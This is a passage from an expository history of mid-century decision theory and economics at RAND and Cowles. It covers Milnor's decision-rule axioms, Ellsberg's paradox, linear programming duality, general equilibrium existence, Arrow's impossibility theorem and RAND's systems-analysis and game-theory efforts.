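- Hurwicz's rule is to give each plan's best result a weight α, its worst result a weight 1 − α, and choose the highest total. A larger α expresses more optimism.
- The statistician Leonard Savage's rule, minimax regret, is to compare each result with the best that any plan could have achieved in that state. The shortfall is the regret, and the planner chooses the plan whose greatest regret is smallest.

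A well-known example shows how much the choice of rule can matter. Hurwicz's α is ½ here.

| Plan | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | Average | Worst | Hurwicz | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | **1.25** | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **1** | 1 | 3 |
| C | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | **2** | 2 |
| D | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | **1** |

A planner would choose A under Laplace's rule, B under Wald's, C under Hurwicz's and D under Savage's. Milnor, a young Princeton mathematician consulting for RAND, therefore compared the rules' general properties instead of their answers. His *Games Against Nature* (1951) lists conditions that a reasonable rule might satisfy and works out which rules satisfy them. Arrow had used the same axiomatic approach in his impossibility theorem on voting.

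All four rules satisfy six of Milnor's ten axioms:

- Ordering: the rule ranks all the plans consistently.
- Symmetry: the labels of the plans and states do not matter.
- Strong domination: a plan that is better in every state ranks higher.
- Continuity: tiny changes in the figures do not suddenly reverse a clear preference.
- Linearity: multiplying all the figures by the same positive number, or adding the same number to all of them, changes nothing.
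- Special row adjunction: adding a plan that beats all the others in no state leaves their ranking unchanged.

The four rules differ on the remaining axioms.

| Axiom | Laplace | Wald | Hurwicz | Savage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row adjunction: adding any new plan leaves the ranking of the old ones unchanged | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Column linearity: adding the same bonus to every plan in one state changes nothing | Yes | No | No | Yes |
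| Column duplication: listing the same state twice changes nothing | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Convexity: if two plans are equally good, an even mixture of them is no worse | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The four plans above can illustrate these failures. If someone lists State 2 twice, the totals for A and C become 7 and 8, and a follower of Laplace switches from A to C. If every plan gets a bonus of 2 in States 3 and 4, a follower of Wald switches from B to A. If a fifth plan pays 4 in State 3 and nothing elsewhere, a follower of Savage switches from D to B, although they would not choose the new plan.

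Milnor also proved that Laplace's rule is the only one that satisfies ordering, symmetry, strong domination, row adjunction and column linearity. It fails column duplication, so no rule can satisfy every axiom on the list.

People still disagree about which axiom to give up. TU Delft's *Games Against Nature* (2010), a set of lecture slides, favours Laplace's rule because it attaches great importance to row adjunction and none to column duplication. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) reviews a related set of axioms from Arrow and Hurwicz and finds convincing grounds for rejecting both Laplace's and Savage's rules. Under the Arrow–Hurwicz axioms, only the best and worst results of each plan matter, so a plan that pays 10 in 99 states and 0 in one ranks no higher than a plan that pays 10 in one state and 0 in 99. Someone who is completely ignorant has no grounds for thinking that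 the 99 states are more likely than the one, so this ranking is less absurd than it looks.

*Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020), a post on a philosophy blog, points out that Hurwicz's axiomatic treatment for Cowles preceded Milnor's and took its axioms from a Cowles discussion paper by Herman Chernoff. Milnor's version reached more readers through the published volume of the 1952 conference.

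The rules are still used, particularly Wald's and Savage's. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) considers both for cases in which the data are consistent with several theories, which is Cowles's identification problem as faced by someone who has to act anyway. RAND's policy analysts also use regret a good deal, according to the TU Delft slides. But the old objection still applies. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) gives an example in which a planner who minimises regret prefers plan y to x, z to y and x to z when comparing two plans at a time. Someone who removes one of the three plans can therefore determine which of the others the planner picks.

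### Ellsberg's urns

By the late 1950s many decision theorists thought that Savage had made such rules largely unnecessary. In 1954 he had shown that anyone whose choices satisfy seven postulates acts as if they were maximising expected utility with personal probabilities, even where no objective probabilities exist. Daniel Ellsberg, who joined RAND as a strategic analyst in 1959, admired the theory but doubted that every uncertainty could be treated like the spin of a roulette wheel.

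Ellsberg imagined two urns, each holding 100 balls that are either red or black. The first holds exactly 50 of each colour, and the second holds them in an unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet on the first urn, whether they are betting $100 on red or on black. Their choice for red suggests they think a red ball is less than 50% likely in the second urn, and their choice for black suggests they think the same of a black ball. The two probabilities must add up to 100%, so no set of probabilities fits both choices.

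His better-known example uses one urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Each winning bet pays $100. The estimated chances assume equal numbers of black and yellow balls.

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow | Estimated chance of winning | Lowest possible chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | $0 | $100 | $0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
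| Black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Most people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on black-or-yellow than on red-or-yellow. Together, these preferences violate Savage's sure-thing principle, which says that a result two bets share should not affect the choice between them. The bets within each pair pay the same if the ball is yellow, and the two choices are identical if yellow is ignored. Anyone who prefers red to black should therefore also prefer red-or-yellow to black-or-yellow.

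The older rules don't explain this behaviour either. Every bet has a best result of $100 and a worst of $0, so a follower of Wald or Hurwicz would be indifferent between the bets. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) argued that people were responding to ambiguity in a deliberate and orderly way. Many don't expect the worst, but they act as though bad outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates suggest.

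His own rule weights the estimated chance of winning by ρ, the confidence in the estimate, and the lowest possible chance by 1 − ρ. With ρ = ½, red scores 1/3 and black 1/6, while black-or-yellow scores 2/3 and red-or-yellow 1/2. The rule matches the common choices for any ρ below 1 and reduces to expected utility at ρ = 1.

Ellsberg wanted to know whether careful people would stand by their choices after seeing the conflict with Savage's postulates, so he put the questions to leading theorists. The economist Paul Samuelson kept to the postulates. Marschak violated them without embarrassment, and Savage also violated them when Ellsberg last tested him.

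The decision theorist Howard Raiffa replied by supposing that a coin toss decides which bet a person gets. In one package, heads gives a bet on red and tails gives a bet on black-or-yellow, the two popular bets. In the other, heads gives a bet on black and tails gives a bet on red-or-yellow. Someone who prefers the popular bets should apparently prefer the package that contains them, yet both packages win exactly half the time whatever colour is drawn. Ellsberg answered that the coin had changed the problem. That seems right, since the coin removes the ambiguity that people were trying to avoid. But anyone with a coin can also turn a bet on the unknown urn into an even chance, by tossing the coin to choose between red and black, which makes the preference for the known urn harder to defend.

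Laboratory experiments from the mid-1960s onwards confirmed that Ellsberg's pattern was common. In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms for a related rule, in which a person considers a set of probability distributions and judges each action by its lowest expected utility under them. Economists have since used such models to study why investors avoid unfamiliar assets. None of the models is as widely accepted as Savage's theory once was, and most economists still treat Savage's postulates as the standard for rational choice.

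## The 1949 conference and general equilibrium theory

When Tjalling Koopmans became the Cowles Commission's research director in the summer of 1948, most of the econometrics team had left, and the Commission was losing the support of the Rockefeller Foundation and the Social Science Research Council. In January 1949 he signed a contract with RAND for work on the "Theory of Resource Allocation". Düppe and Weintraub trace his connection with RAND to his years at Princeton, where he worked with Samuel Wilks, one of the consultants who planned RAND's first mathematical research.

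The contract did not force a new subject on Koopmans. He had studied the routing of merchant ships during the war, and when George Dantzig visited Cowles in June 1947 the two discovered that they shared the same interests. But RAND's money helped to turn one man's interest into the Commission's main work. (Historians disagree about how far military funding shaped the theory itself.)

### Five days in Chicago

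The contract required Koopmans to bring together people working on such problems. He had already discussed a conference with several of them in December 1948, in a hotel room at the American Economic Association's annual meeting. The conference took place in Chicago from 20 to 24 June 1949. Koopmans sent invitations only about a month ahead and circulated drafts a few weeks beforehand. About 50 people came, and the programme had 34 papers.

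| Group | Some of those present | What they brought |
|---|---|---|
| RAND and the Air Force | George Dantzig, Marshall Wood, George Brown; Paul Samuelson, visiting RAND from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology | Models for planning Air Force supplies, the simplex method, ways of computing solutions |
| Princeton | Albert Tucker, Harold Kuhn, David Gale (who had just moved to Brown University), Oskar Morgenstern | The mathematics that connects linear programming with game theory; a warning from Morgenstern about inaccurate data |
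| Cowles | Tjalling Koopmans, Kenneth Arrow, Herbert Simon, Murray Gerstenhaber | A theory of production and prices, models of technological change, the geometry of convex sets |
| Harvard Economic Project | Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen | Wassily Leontief's input-output analysis, which tracks what industries buy from one another |

Most of these models assume that each productive activity uses inputs and yields outputs in fixed ratios. A bakery might need an hour of labour and two kilos of flour for every three loaves, however many it bakes. Bakers can often replace labour with machines, and the models can allow for this by treating baking by hand and baking by machine as two activities that a bakery can combine. Samuelson and Georgescu-Roegen independently showed that in a simple Leontief economy where labour is the only scarce input that industries cannot make, the cheapest technique in each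 industry stays the same whatever consumers want. An economist would then see fixed ratios even though firms could have chosen other techniques.

Koopmans published the conference volume in 1951. He grouped its 25 papers under programming, applications, convex sets and computation, according to *Activity analysis of production and allocation* (1952), a review for mathematicians. He told contributors that they could credit ideas to people as well as to publications, since much of the subject had developed in conversation. Few economists outside the group paid attention at first, but the ideas spread quickly among specialists. In a late review of the book, *Activity Analysis of Production and Allocation* (1954), Barna remarked that some of the novelty had already worn off.

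### Linear programming and its prices

Suppose a carpenter has four working days and enough oak for three tables. Every table takes a day. An oak table earns $300 and a pine table $200, and pine is free and plentiful. If x is the number of oak tables and y the number of pine tables, the carpenter's problem, in hundreds of dollars, is to

- maximise 3x + 2y
- with x + y ≤ 4 (days) and x ≤ 3 (oak), where neither x nor y is negative.

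The best plan is x = 3 and y = 1, which earns 11, or $1,100. On a graph, the possible plans form a four-sided figure with corners at (0, 0), (3, 0), (3, 1) and (0, 4). At least one corner is always among the best plans, so Dantzig's simplex method moves from corner to neighbouring corner as long as the value rises. Here it can go from (0, 0), worth 0, to (3, 0), worth 9, and on to (3, 1), worth 11. The next corner, (0, 4), is worth only 8, so the method stops.

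Every linear programme has a partner, its dual. Imagine a buyer who wants to take over the carpenter's days and oak as cheaply as possible, at a price p for each day and q for each table's worth of oak. The carpenter will refuse if a table would earn more than the buyer is offering for the day and the wood that go into it. The buyer's problem is therefore to

- minimise 4p + 3q
- with p + q ≥ 3 (oak tables) and p ≥ 2 (pine tables), where neither p nor q is negative.

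The cheapest acceptable offer is p = 2 and q = 1. It costs 11, exactly what the carpenter can earn. No acceptable offer can cost less than a feasible plan earns, because

- 3x + 2y ≤ (p + q)x + py = p(x + y) + qx ≤ 4p + 3q.

The duality theorem is the harder result that the best plan and the cheapest offer have the same value if the programme has a solution. Anyone who finds a plan and a set of prices that both come to 11 therefore knows that neither can be improved.

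Dual prices measure scarcity. A fifth day would let the carpenter make another pine table, which adds 2. Oak for a fourth table would let the carpenter replace the pine table with an oak one, which adds 1. The price of oak would then fall to zero, because the carpenter would have no day left to use oak for a fifth table.

Dantzig learned about duality from von Neumann on 1 October 1947. He sketched the Air Force's planning problem on a blackboard in under a minute. "Oh that!" von Neumann said, and lectured on its mathematics for an hour and a half. He suspected that linear programming was equivalent to his own theory of zero-sum games. In the carpenter's case, imagine an opponent who chooses p and q while the carpenter chooses x and y, and suppose the carpenter receives

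- 3x + 2y + p(4 − x − y) + q(3 − x).

The carpenter pays the opponent for using too many days or too much oak, and is paid for any left over. The carpenter can secure 11 whatever the opponent does by choosing x = 3 and y = 1, but can get no more than 11 if the opponent chooses p = 2 and q = 1. Ann and Ben could each secure the value of their coin game in the same way. Gale, Kuhn and Tucker published the general connection between linear programming and game theory in 1951.

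### Prices without a market

Economists saw that these prices could work like market prices. If the carpenter had to pay $200 for each day and $100 for each table's worth of oak, both kinds of table would break even. A stool that took a day and earned $150 would lose $50, so the best plan would leave it out. A planner in charge of thousands of workshops might therefore announce prices and tell the managers to drop whatever lost money, without knowing every workshop's methods. The prices are not quite enough, because tables break even in any quantity and the managers would still have to learn how many to make. The economist Robert Dorfman recalled how excited Koopmans was by the idea that a competitive economy solves a vast linear programme, with market prices as its dual variables.

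This was a delicate subject in 1949. Before the war, Ludwig von Mises had argued that a socialist state could not calculate prices sensibly, and Oskar Lange, who later worked with the Cowles group, had replied that it could. Düppe and Weintraub describe how Koopmans tried to keep politics out of the theory. He left talks about the Soviet economy out of the volume, though he kept the references to Mises and Lange that Samuelson had advised him to drop. He preferred examples such as deciding where a railway should send its empty wagons, for which there is no market even in a capitalist country. In March 1950 he was still unsure what to call the dual prices. He liked "efficiency prices" best but worried that the word "price" suggested a market.

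The conference also founded the field of mathematical programming, which economists soon left. In 1951 Dantzig and two colleagues organised a meeting on linear inequalities and programming, and nobody who would matter to Cowles or to economics attended. Mathematical programmers count that meeting as the first conference in their series and the 1949 Chicago conference as the zeroth. Koopmans shared the 1975 Nobel prize in economics with the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich, who had discovered linear programming independently. Koopmans hesitated to accept the prize because he thought Dantzig should have had an equal share. While mathematical programming developed as a separate field, economists at Cowles applied the geometry of convex sets to the much older problem of general equilibrium.

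### The existence of equilibrium

In the 1870s Léon Walras described an economy as a system of equations, with supply equal to demand in every market. The prices have to be solved for together because each market affects others. If coffee becomes more expensive, people buy more tea, and tea growers then compete with other employers for workers. Walras's system had as many equations as unknowns, but that does not guarantee a solution. The equation x² = −1 has one unknown and no real solution, and other systems can be solved only with negative prices. Wald proved in Vienna in the 1930s that solutions exist in some special cases.

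In the autumn of 1951 Arrow, by then at Stanford, sent the Commission a much more general proof. Gerard Debreu, a French mathematician who had joined Cowles the year before, told Koopmans he was interested in similar problems, and Koopmans gave him Arrow's paper. According to Takami, Debreu wrote to Arrow, who suggested that they work together. Lionel McKenzie, who had come from Duke University to study with the Cowles economists, independently published a similar proof slightly earlier. All three later called the 1949 conference crucial to their work. Debreu did not reach the United States until the autumn of 1949, so he presumably benefited through the conference papers and his colleagues at Cowles.

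Arrow and Debreu (1954), in *Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy*, define an equilibrium by four conditions:

- Each firm chooses the plan that makes the most profit at the given prices.
- Each consumer chooses the best bundle of goods that he or she can afford from wages, sales of possessions and dividends.
- No price is negative, and at least one is positive.
- Demand does not exceed supply for any good, and any good in surplus has a price of zero.

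They prove that an equilibrium exists under these assumptions:

- Firms can shut down, and can scale down or combine any of their possible plans.
- Nobody can produce something from nothing or run production in reverse.
- Consumers' preferences have no sudden jumps, and there is always something that each consumer would like better.
- If a consumer prefers one bundle to another, any mixture of the two is better than the worse one.
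- Every consumer starts with some of every good to sell, and consumers own all the firms.

The assumption about scaling down excludes economies of scale, which can prevent an equilibrium. Suppose a car maker can build either no cars or 1,000, and must charge $20,000 a car to cover its costs. It will build none if the price is lower and 1,000 if the price is higher. If buyers want 400 cars at $20,000, no price makes supply equal demand.

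Arrow and Debreu's first theorem assumes that everyone starts with some of every good, which they admit is unrealistic. The assumption ensures that everyone has an income. If a person's only asset became worthless, his or her demand could jump, and the proof would fail. Their second theorem replaces this assumption with a more plausible one, that everyone can do at least one kind of work that is always productive, along with some technical conditions.

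### The fixed-point argument

With only two goods, an equilibrium is easy to find. Let the price of bread be p and the price of wine 1 − p, since only relative prices matter. Suppose people want more bread than there is when p is close to 0, and less than there is when p is close to 1. If demand changes without jumps, it must equal supply at some price in between. With thousands of goods, the possible prices no longer lie along a single line, so mathematicians use Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. By this theorem, any continuous rule that moves each point of a disc to a point of the same disc must leave at least one point where it was. The same holds for solid balls and similar shapes in any number of dimensions.

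The HET Website's *Existence of Equilibrium* traces how this idea reached economics. Von Neumann generalised Brouwer's theorem in 1937, Shizuo Kakutani simplified the result in 1941, and Nash used Kakutani's version to prove that games have equilibria. In 1952 Debreu extended Nash's result to games in which one player's choices limit what another can do. He needed this extension because prices limit what consumers can afford.

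Arrow and Debreu could then treat the economy as a game between the consumers, the firms and a fictitious "market participant" who sets the prices. The market participant tries to maximise the total value of excess demand, which is the sum over all goods of price × (demand − supply), and so has a reason to raise the prices of scarce goods. Debreu's theorem guarantees that this game has an equilibrium. Three further steps show that it is also an equilibrium of the market:

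1. Consumers always want something better, so they spend all their income. The total value of excess demand is therefore zero.
2. If demand exceeded supply for some good, the market participant could set its price to 1 and every other price to 0, and so make the total positive. But zero is already the best the market participant can do, so demand exceeds supply for no good.
3. No term in the sum is positive, and the terms add up to zero, so every term is zero. Any good in surplus must therefore have a price of zero.

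In 1951 Arrow and Debreu separately found a simple proof that an equilibrium is efficient, meaning that no other feasible arrangement would make everyone better off. Suppose some arrangement did. Each person's new bundle would cost more than their income at the equilibrium prices, because otherwise they would have bought it already. Together the new bundles would cost more than everyone's total income. But firms are already making as much profit as they can at those prices, so the economy cannot produce goods worth that much. Geanakoplos, in *Kenneth Arrow’s Contributions to General Equilibrium*, considers this the most important argument in neoclassical economics. He adds that it occurred to Arrow during a talk about housing. Older proofs assumed that everyone consumes some of every good, but most people live in only one kind of house.

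Arrow extended the theory in 1953 by treating a good as a different commodity in different circumstances. An umbrella if it rains, for example, is a different commodity from an umbrella if it doesn't. The same reasoning applies to money. Suppose a promise to pay $1 if it rains costs 30 cents and a promise to pay $1 if it doesn't costs 60 cents. A bond that pays $1 either way should then cost 90 cents. Financial economists still price complicated securities by breaking them into such promises.

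### What the existence theorem leaves open

An efficient equilibrium may be very unfair, for instance if one person owns nearly everything. Arrow and Debreu state that they did not investigate whether an economy has only one equilibrium or whether prices would move towards it. The market participant is a mathematical device with no counterpart in real markets.

Walras had supposed that prices would reach equilibrium by rising when demand exceeded supply and falling when it fell short. From 1958, Arrow and Hurwicz proved that this process works in several kinds of economy. But in 1960 Herbert Scarf described an economy with three goods in which prices circle the only equilibrium forever, much as the players' frequencies do in Shapley's example of fictitious play.

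In 1973 and 1974 Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Debreu showed why stronger assumptions about individual rationality would not solve the problem. When consumers all have well-behaved preferences, their total excess demand changes continuously with prices, depends only on relative prices and always has a value of zero. They proved that, as long as no price is too close to zero, any function with these properties is the total excess demand of some economy of rational consumers, so rationality imposes essentially no other restrictions.

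For example, the excess demand for bread could be zero at p = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. If the price started just above 0.5, demand would exceed supply and the price would climb to 0.75. If it started just below 0.5, it would fall to 0.25. Excess demand can be zero at several prices because prices affect incomes. When the price of bread rises, people who sell bread become richer and may buy more of it.

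An economist who wants to predict a single outcome therefore has to assume something about how tastes and incomes differ between people. These results ended the hope of deriving uniqueness and stability from individual rationality alone. They do not show that real economies are unstable, and the theory can still be tested, since data on individual incomes as well as prices could contradict it. The model has lasted, and Geanakoplos finds it central to finance, international trade and macroeconomics, often in versions that drop some of the original assumptions.

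### Arrow's impossibility theorem

An economy usually has many efficient outcomes, and a society needs some way to rank them if it wants to choose between them. Arrow had found a serious obstacle to ranking them during his 1948 visit to RAND, before the Chicago conference.

RAND's analysts were applying game theory to the United States and the Soviet Union. Olaf Helmer told Arrow that this bothered him, because the utilities in game theory belong to individuals, and a country is not an individual. In *An Interview with Kenneth J. Arrow* (Kelly, 1987), Arrow recalls answering that the economist Abram Bergson had already dealt with the problem with a "social welfare function", which combines the welfare of many people. Helmer asked him to write an explanation.

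Neither institute had planned this work. Cowles had hired Arrow mainly for statistics but let him do as he liked, and by his own account he had spent his first year there on little of importance. He had, however, studied the logic of rankings since his student days. He had also once tried to work out how a firm's owners would choose investments by majority vote, and had found that their choices could go round in a circle. Three voters and three options are enough to show this:

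- Voter 1 ranks A first, then B, then C.
- Voter 2 ranks B first, then C, then A.
- Voter 3 ranks C first, then A, then B.

Two of the three voters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Arrow tried other voting rules, but they also failed, and he began to suspect that every rule would. He tried to design a rule with different dictators for different pairs of options, and found that a dictator for one pair had to be the dictator for the others too. He saw the whole proof one night when he was sleeping badly. Koopmans thought the name "impossibility theorem" was too pessimistic, so Arrow published the result as a "possibility theorem".

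Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives the modern version, which has five conditions for a rule that turns individual rankings into a social one:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- Social ordering: the result is always a consistent ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone prefers A to B, society ranks A above B.
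- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose strict preferences society always follows.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: society's ranking of A and B depends only on how each person ranks A against B.

The theorem is that no rule satisfies all five if there are more than two options and a finite number of people.

A voter who can get A ranked above B against everyone else's opposition must be a dictator. Suppose this voter ranks A first, B second and C third, and all the others put B above both A and C. Society ranks A above B because of the voter's power, and B above C because everyone agrees, so it must rank A above C. The others may rank A and C either way, so by independence this voter alone decides between A and C. Similar steps extend the voter's power to every other pair.

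The proof must also show that some voter has this power. By weak Pareto, all the voters together can get A above B. Take the smallest group that can get one option, say A, above another, say B, when everyone else is opposed. If the group has more than one member, pick one and give that person voter 1's ranking. Give the other members voter 3's ranking and everyone outside the group voter 2's. Society then ranks A above B. If it also ranks C above B, it does so though only the other members wanted that. If it doesn't, it must rank A above C, though only the person picked wanted that. Either way a smaller group has the power, which is a contradiction, so the smallest group must be a single voter.

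Critics have argued most about independence. Under the Borda count, each voter gives two points to a first choice and one to a second. The three voters above produce a three-way tie. If voter 1 switches to B, A, C, then C beats A by three points to two, although no voter has changed how they rank A against C. A voter who puts other options between A and C may care more about the difference between them, which could justify the new result, but independence forbids a rule to use this information. Arrow thought there was no meaningful way to compare the strength of different people's preferences. Amartya Sen later extended the framework to allow such comparisons, which makes more rules possible.

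Another solution is to restrict the rankings people may have. If the options run from left to right and each voter likes an option less the further it is from their favourite in either direction, majority voting does not produce cycles. Arrow worked this out at Cowles too, but Duncan Black published it before Arrow had written it up.

The theorem means that there is no general method of the kind Arrow had promised Helmer, at least not one that uses rankings alone. An analyst can still treat a government as a single player, which may be reasonable if a few leaders make the decisions. But the analyst then needs evidence about what those leaders want, and cannot assume that their aims combine the preferences of the whole population.

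## What failed at both institutes

After Arrow's theorem, an analyst could no longer assume that a country had one consistent set of aims. By about 1950, RAND's analysts had found that they could not say with confidence what even a single organization, the Air Force, should want from its bombers.

Some failures lie in how a theory is applied. Klein's early models forecast badly, but the mathematics of simultaneous equations was sound. Other failures lie in the theory itself, as when economists learned that rational behaviour alone does not guarantee a single, stable market equilibrium. An institution can also fail, even while its research is going well, usually because its people or patrons can no longer work together.

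### The strategic bombing study

The mathematician Edwin Paxson led RAND's first large systems analysis. His team tried to find the best way for the Air Force to bomb the Soviet Union. In a talk around 1955, RAND said it started with this subject because many of its first staff came from the aircraft industry and thought they knew something about aeroplanes, and because the Air Force had urgent decisions to make about long-range bombers.

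Like an economist, RAND defined "best" as the most capability for a given amount of resources. It also had a reasonable argument for systems analysis. A bombing campaign depends on engineering, supplies, enemy defences and politics, and nobody is an expert in more than one or two of these. A general's intuition about the whole campaign therefore deserves less trust than an engineer's intuition about an engine, and a team of experts from different fields might do better.

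Simple calculations had sometimes worked very well during the war. American Heritage's *Scientists At War* describes how the British physicist Patrick Blackett and his colleagues studied air attacks on German submarines in 1941. Aircrews set their depth charges to explode 100 feet down, because a submarine that saw an aircraft coming had time, on average, to dive that far. But pilots could no longer tell where a submarine that deep was, so they almost always missed. The submarines they could hit had spotted the aircraft late and were only about 25 feet down. Blackett's group recommended setting the charges for that depth. The results improved so much that captured German crews thought the British had a new explosive.

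Blackett had a clear aim, sinking submarines, and records of many past attacks. Paxson's team had no such records, because nobody had fought a nuclear war against a well-defended country. Its aim was also much harder to define. The team calculated results for more than 400,000 combinations of bombers and bombs. It finished soon after the United States discovered that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb, years earlier than the American military had expected.

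Hounshell calls the study a debacle. Paxson's team assumed that the whole campaign would be a single strike, and looked for the most damage per dollar. Its answer was a huge fleet of cheap, mass-produced bombers much like those of the Second World War. Nearly all the Air Force's officers were pilots, who wanted an aircraft far better than any they had, and they hated the study. Their preference was a weak objection, but the team had also made a serious mistake by ignoring how little fissile material (the uranium and plutonium used in atomic bombs) the United States had.

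That mistake could change the answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Air Force has $800 million for one strike. Each bomber can carry one atomic bomb, which destroys one target if the bomber gets through.

| | Cheap bombers | Advanced bombers |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of each bomber | $2 million | $8 million |
| Chance of getting through | 40% | 80% |
| Number the budget can buy | 400 | 100 |
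| Targets destroyed if bombs are plentiful | 160 | 80 |
| Targets destroyed with only 100 bombs | 40 | 80 |
| Crews lost on the way if bombs are plentiful | 240 | 20 |

Which bomber is better depends on the objective, because the cheap bombers do twice as much damage per dollar and the advanced bombers do twice as much damage per bomb. A pilot might care most about the measure in the last row.

The assumptions matter as much as the objective. If the enemy could shoot down no more than 60 aircraft, the Air Force could send the 300 cheap bombers that had no bombs as decoys. On average, only 15 of the 60 aircraft lost would be carrying bombs, so 85 targets would be destroyed and the cheap bombers would again be the better choice.

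RAND's staff came to call this difficulty the specification problem. They had to ask what they were optimising, what they should optimise, and whether anyone could optimise something as large and uncertain as a nuclear war. A faster computer would not have helped Paxson, because comparing more combinations would only have found the plan that best met the wrong objective.

The study failed as advice to the Air Force, but it benefited theory by helping to prompt Bellman's work on dynamic programming.

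### Smaller problems and better questions

After writing a great deal about the specification problem, RAND's staff tried again with a large study of air defence. In March 1951, ahead of the final report, they sent the Air Force the study's main assumptions and invited officers to scrutinise them (RAND 1951). If Paxson's earlier study had been reviewed this way, an officer who knew how few atomic bombs existed could have caught his mistake.

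Despite better consultation, the air defence study also failed to produce a workable method for planning a whole air war, according to Hounshell. RAND gave up on a general theory of air warfare and decided to look for smaller problems where a good answer would be valuable. This was a retreat from Williams's original ambition, a scientific treatment of war as a whole.

Charles Hitch, the head of the economics department, called the new approach "suboptimisation", meaning that the analyst takes most of the military's plans as given and improves one part. The Korean War and the new NATO alliance helped this approach because they drew RAND's attention from all-out nuclear war to supplies and smaller air campaigns, for which Dantzig's and Bellman's methods were better suited.

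The best-known of the smaller studies was about where to base bombers. In *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases*, Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues (1954) considered how far each base was from its targets, from good places to enter enemy airspace, from its own supplies, and from places where the enemy could launch an attack on it. A base near the Soviet Union shortens the flight to the target, but also makes it easier for the enemy to destroy the bombers on the ground. Wohlstetter and colleagues asked how to base the bombing force already planned for 1956 to 1961, rather than trying to design the best air force. Hounshell thinks this was perhaps the systems study that most affected Air Force policy before 1962.

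A narrow question can still have the wrong objective. *Cost/Effectiveness* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1963) gives the example of Allied convoys in the Second World War. Analysts noticed that large and small convoys lost about the same number of ships, so large convoys lost a smaller percentage. But large convoys had to wait for ships and cargo, travel at the speed of the slowest ship, and queue to unload. By the magazine's account, they delivered less cargo per month. American Heritage counts the discovery that large convoys were safer as a success of wartime analysis. Both descriptions may be right. Fewer losses also leave more ships for later voyages, so the better policy depends partly on how long the war will last.

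RAND tried to teach its client about these limits. Around 1955, roughly 60 officers and civilian scientists came to Santa Monica for a course on what systems analysis could and could not do.

A few of RAND's economists went further and doubted that anyone could plan future weapons in much detail. To save time, parts of the Air Force wanted to order factory tools for a new weapon while engineers were still designing it. Burton Klein (not the Lawrence Klein who built models at Cowles) led a small group that examined how past weapons and other technologies had developed. Its case studies all suggested that technical progress was too unpredictable for such early orders. In a 1958 article in *Fortune*, Klein argued that military research suffered from too much central direction.

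The project also led to two founding papers in the economics of research, one by Richard Nelson and one by Kenneth Arrow. They explained that private firms spend too little on basic research because other people can use the results without paying for them. Hounshell thinks the two papers owed more to the alarm over Sputnik than to the case studies. Even so, the economists would probably not have been working on the subject at RAND if they had still believed systems analysis could account for everything.

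### Game theory and real conflicts

Game theory looked ideal for the early Cold War, which had two main opponents. Planners often imagined a single, intense nuclear exchange, which resembles a two-player zero-sum game with one move. John Williams, who was particularly keen on the theory, persuaded von Neumann to become a part-time consultant in December 1947. In 1954 he published *The Compleat Strategyst*, an introduction for general readers.

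RAND's mathematicians did solve some small military games. In one kind of duel, two aircraft approach each other, each with one shot that is more likely to hit at close range. Each pilot can see whether the other has fired. If one fires and misses, the other can fly closer and hit for certain, so a pilot who waits for the opponent to fire wins whenever the opponent misses. Each pilot should therefore hold fire until their own chance of hitting equals the opponent's chance of missing. If the aircraft are equally good, both should fire at the distance where each has a 50% chance of hitting.

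This is a useful answer to a narrow question, and the model suits that question because only one pilot can win. Two nuclear powers, however, can both gain from a treaty or from making their intentions clear.

A game that allows for common interests is more realistic but gives less definite advice. Suppose two countries are in a crisis, and each can stand firm or back down. The table gives invented payoffs, with country A's first.

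| | B stands firm | B backs down |
|---|---|---|
| A stands firm | −100, −100 | 1, −1 |
| A backs down | −1, 1 | 0, 0 |

If A expects B to back down, A should stand firm, and if A expects B to stand firm, A should back down. The game has two Nash equilibria in which one side stands firm and the other backs down, and a third in which each side stands firm with a probability of 1%. An analyst who advises A can work out all three and still not know what A should do, because that depends on what B expects. Past crises, threats and the leaders' personalities affect those expectations, but the table doesn't include them.

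Hounshell lists other features that RAND's researchers could not fit into a manageable model: many moves, players who join or leave, players who learn, and players who do not behave rationally. Helmer's worry that a country is not an individual also remained unresolved. Hitch concluded, "For our purposes, Game Theory has been quite disappointing." Shapley and several other game theorists eventually left. RAND's economists, who applied more ordinary ideas about cost and scarcity, became more influential at the institute than its game theorists.

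In *Games and Decisions* (1957), R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa observed that many social scientists elsewhere had also become disillusioned with game theory. At first there had been a naive feeling that it had solved innumerable problems in sociology and economics, or would within a few years, and this had not happened. Luce and Raiffa were not hostile to the subject. They thought people had mistaken what kind of theory it was, and saw it as a theory of how people should act if they have certain aims, not of how they do act.

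Von Neumann's and Nash's theorems were correct, but game theory disappointed in military use, mainly because analysts wanted to apply it to conflicts whose rules and payoffs nobody could write down. The theory was also incomplete. For example, it dealt little with players who are unsure of each other's aims until later theorists worked on the problem.

Economists eventually found better uses for game theory, such as designing auctions. A government that sells radio frequencies can write the rules itself, and it knows that the bidders want licences at a low price. That removes much of the uncertainty that had kept RAND's analysts from applying the theory successfully. Hitch's verdict was fair in the 1950s, but it would have been a poor guide to whether the theory would last.

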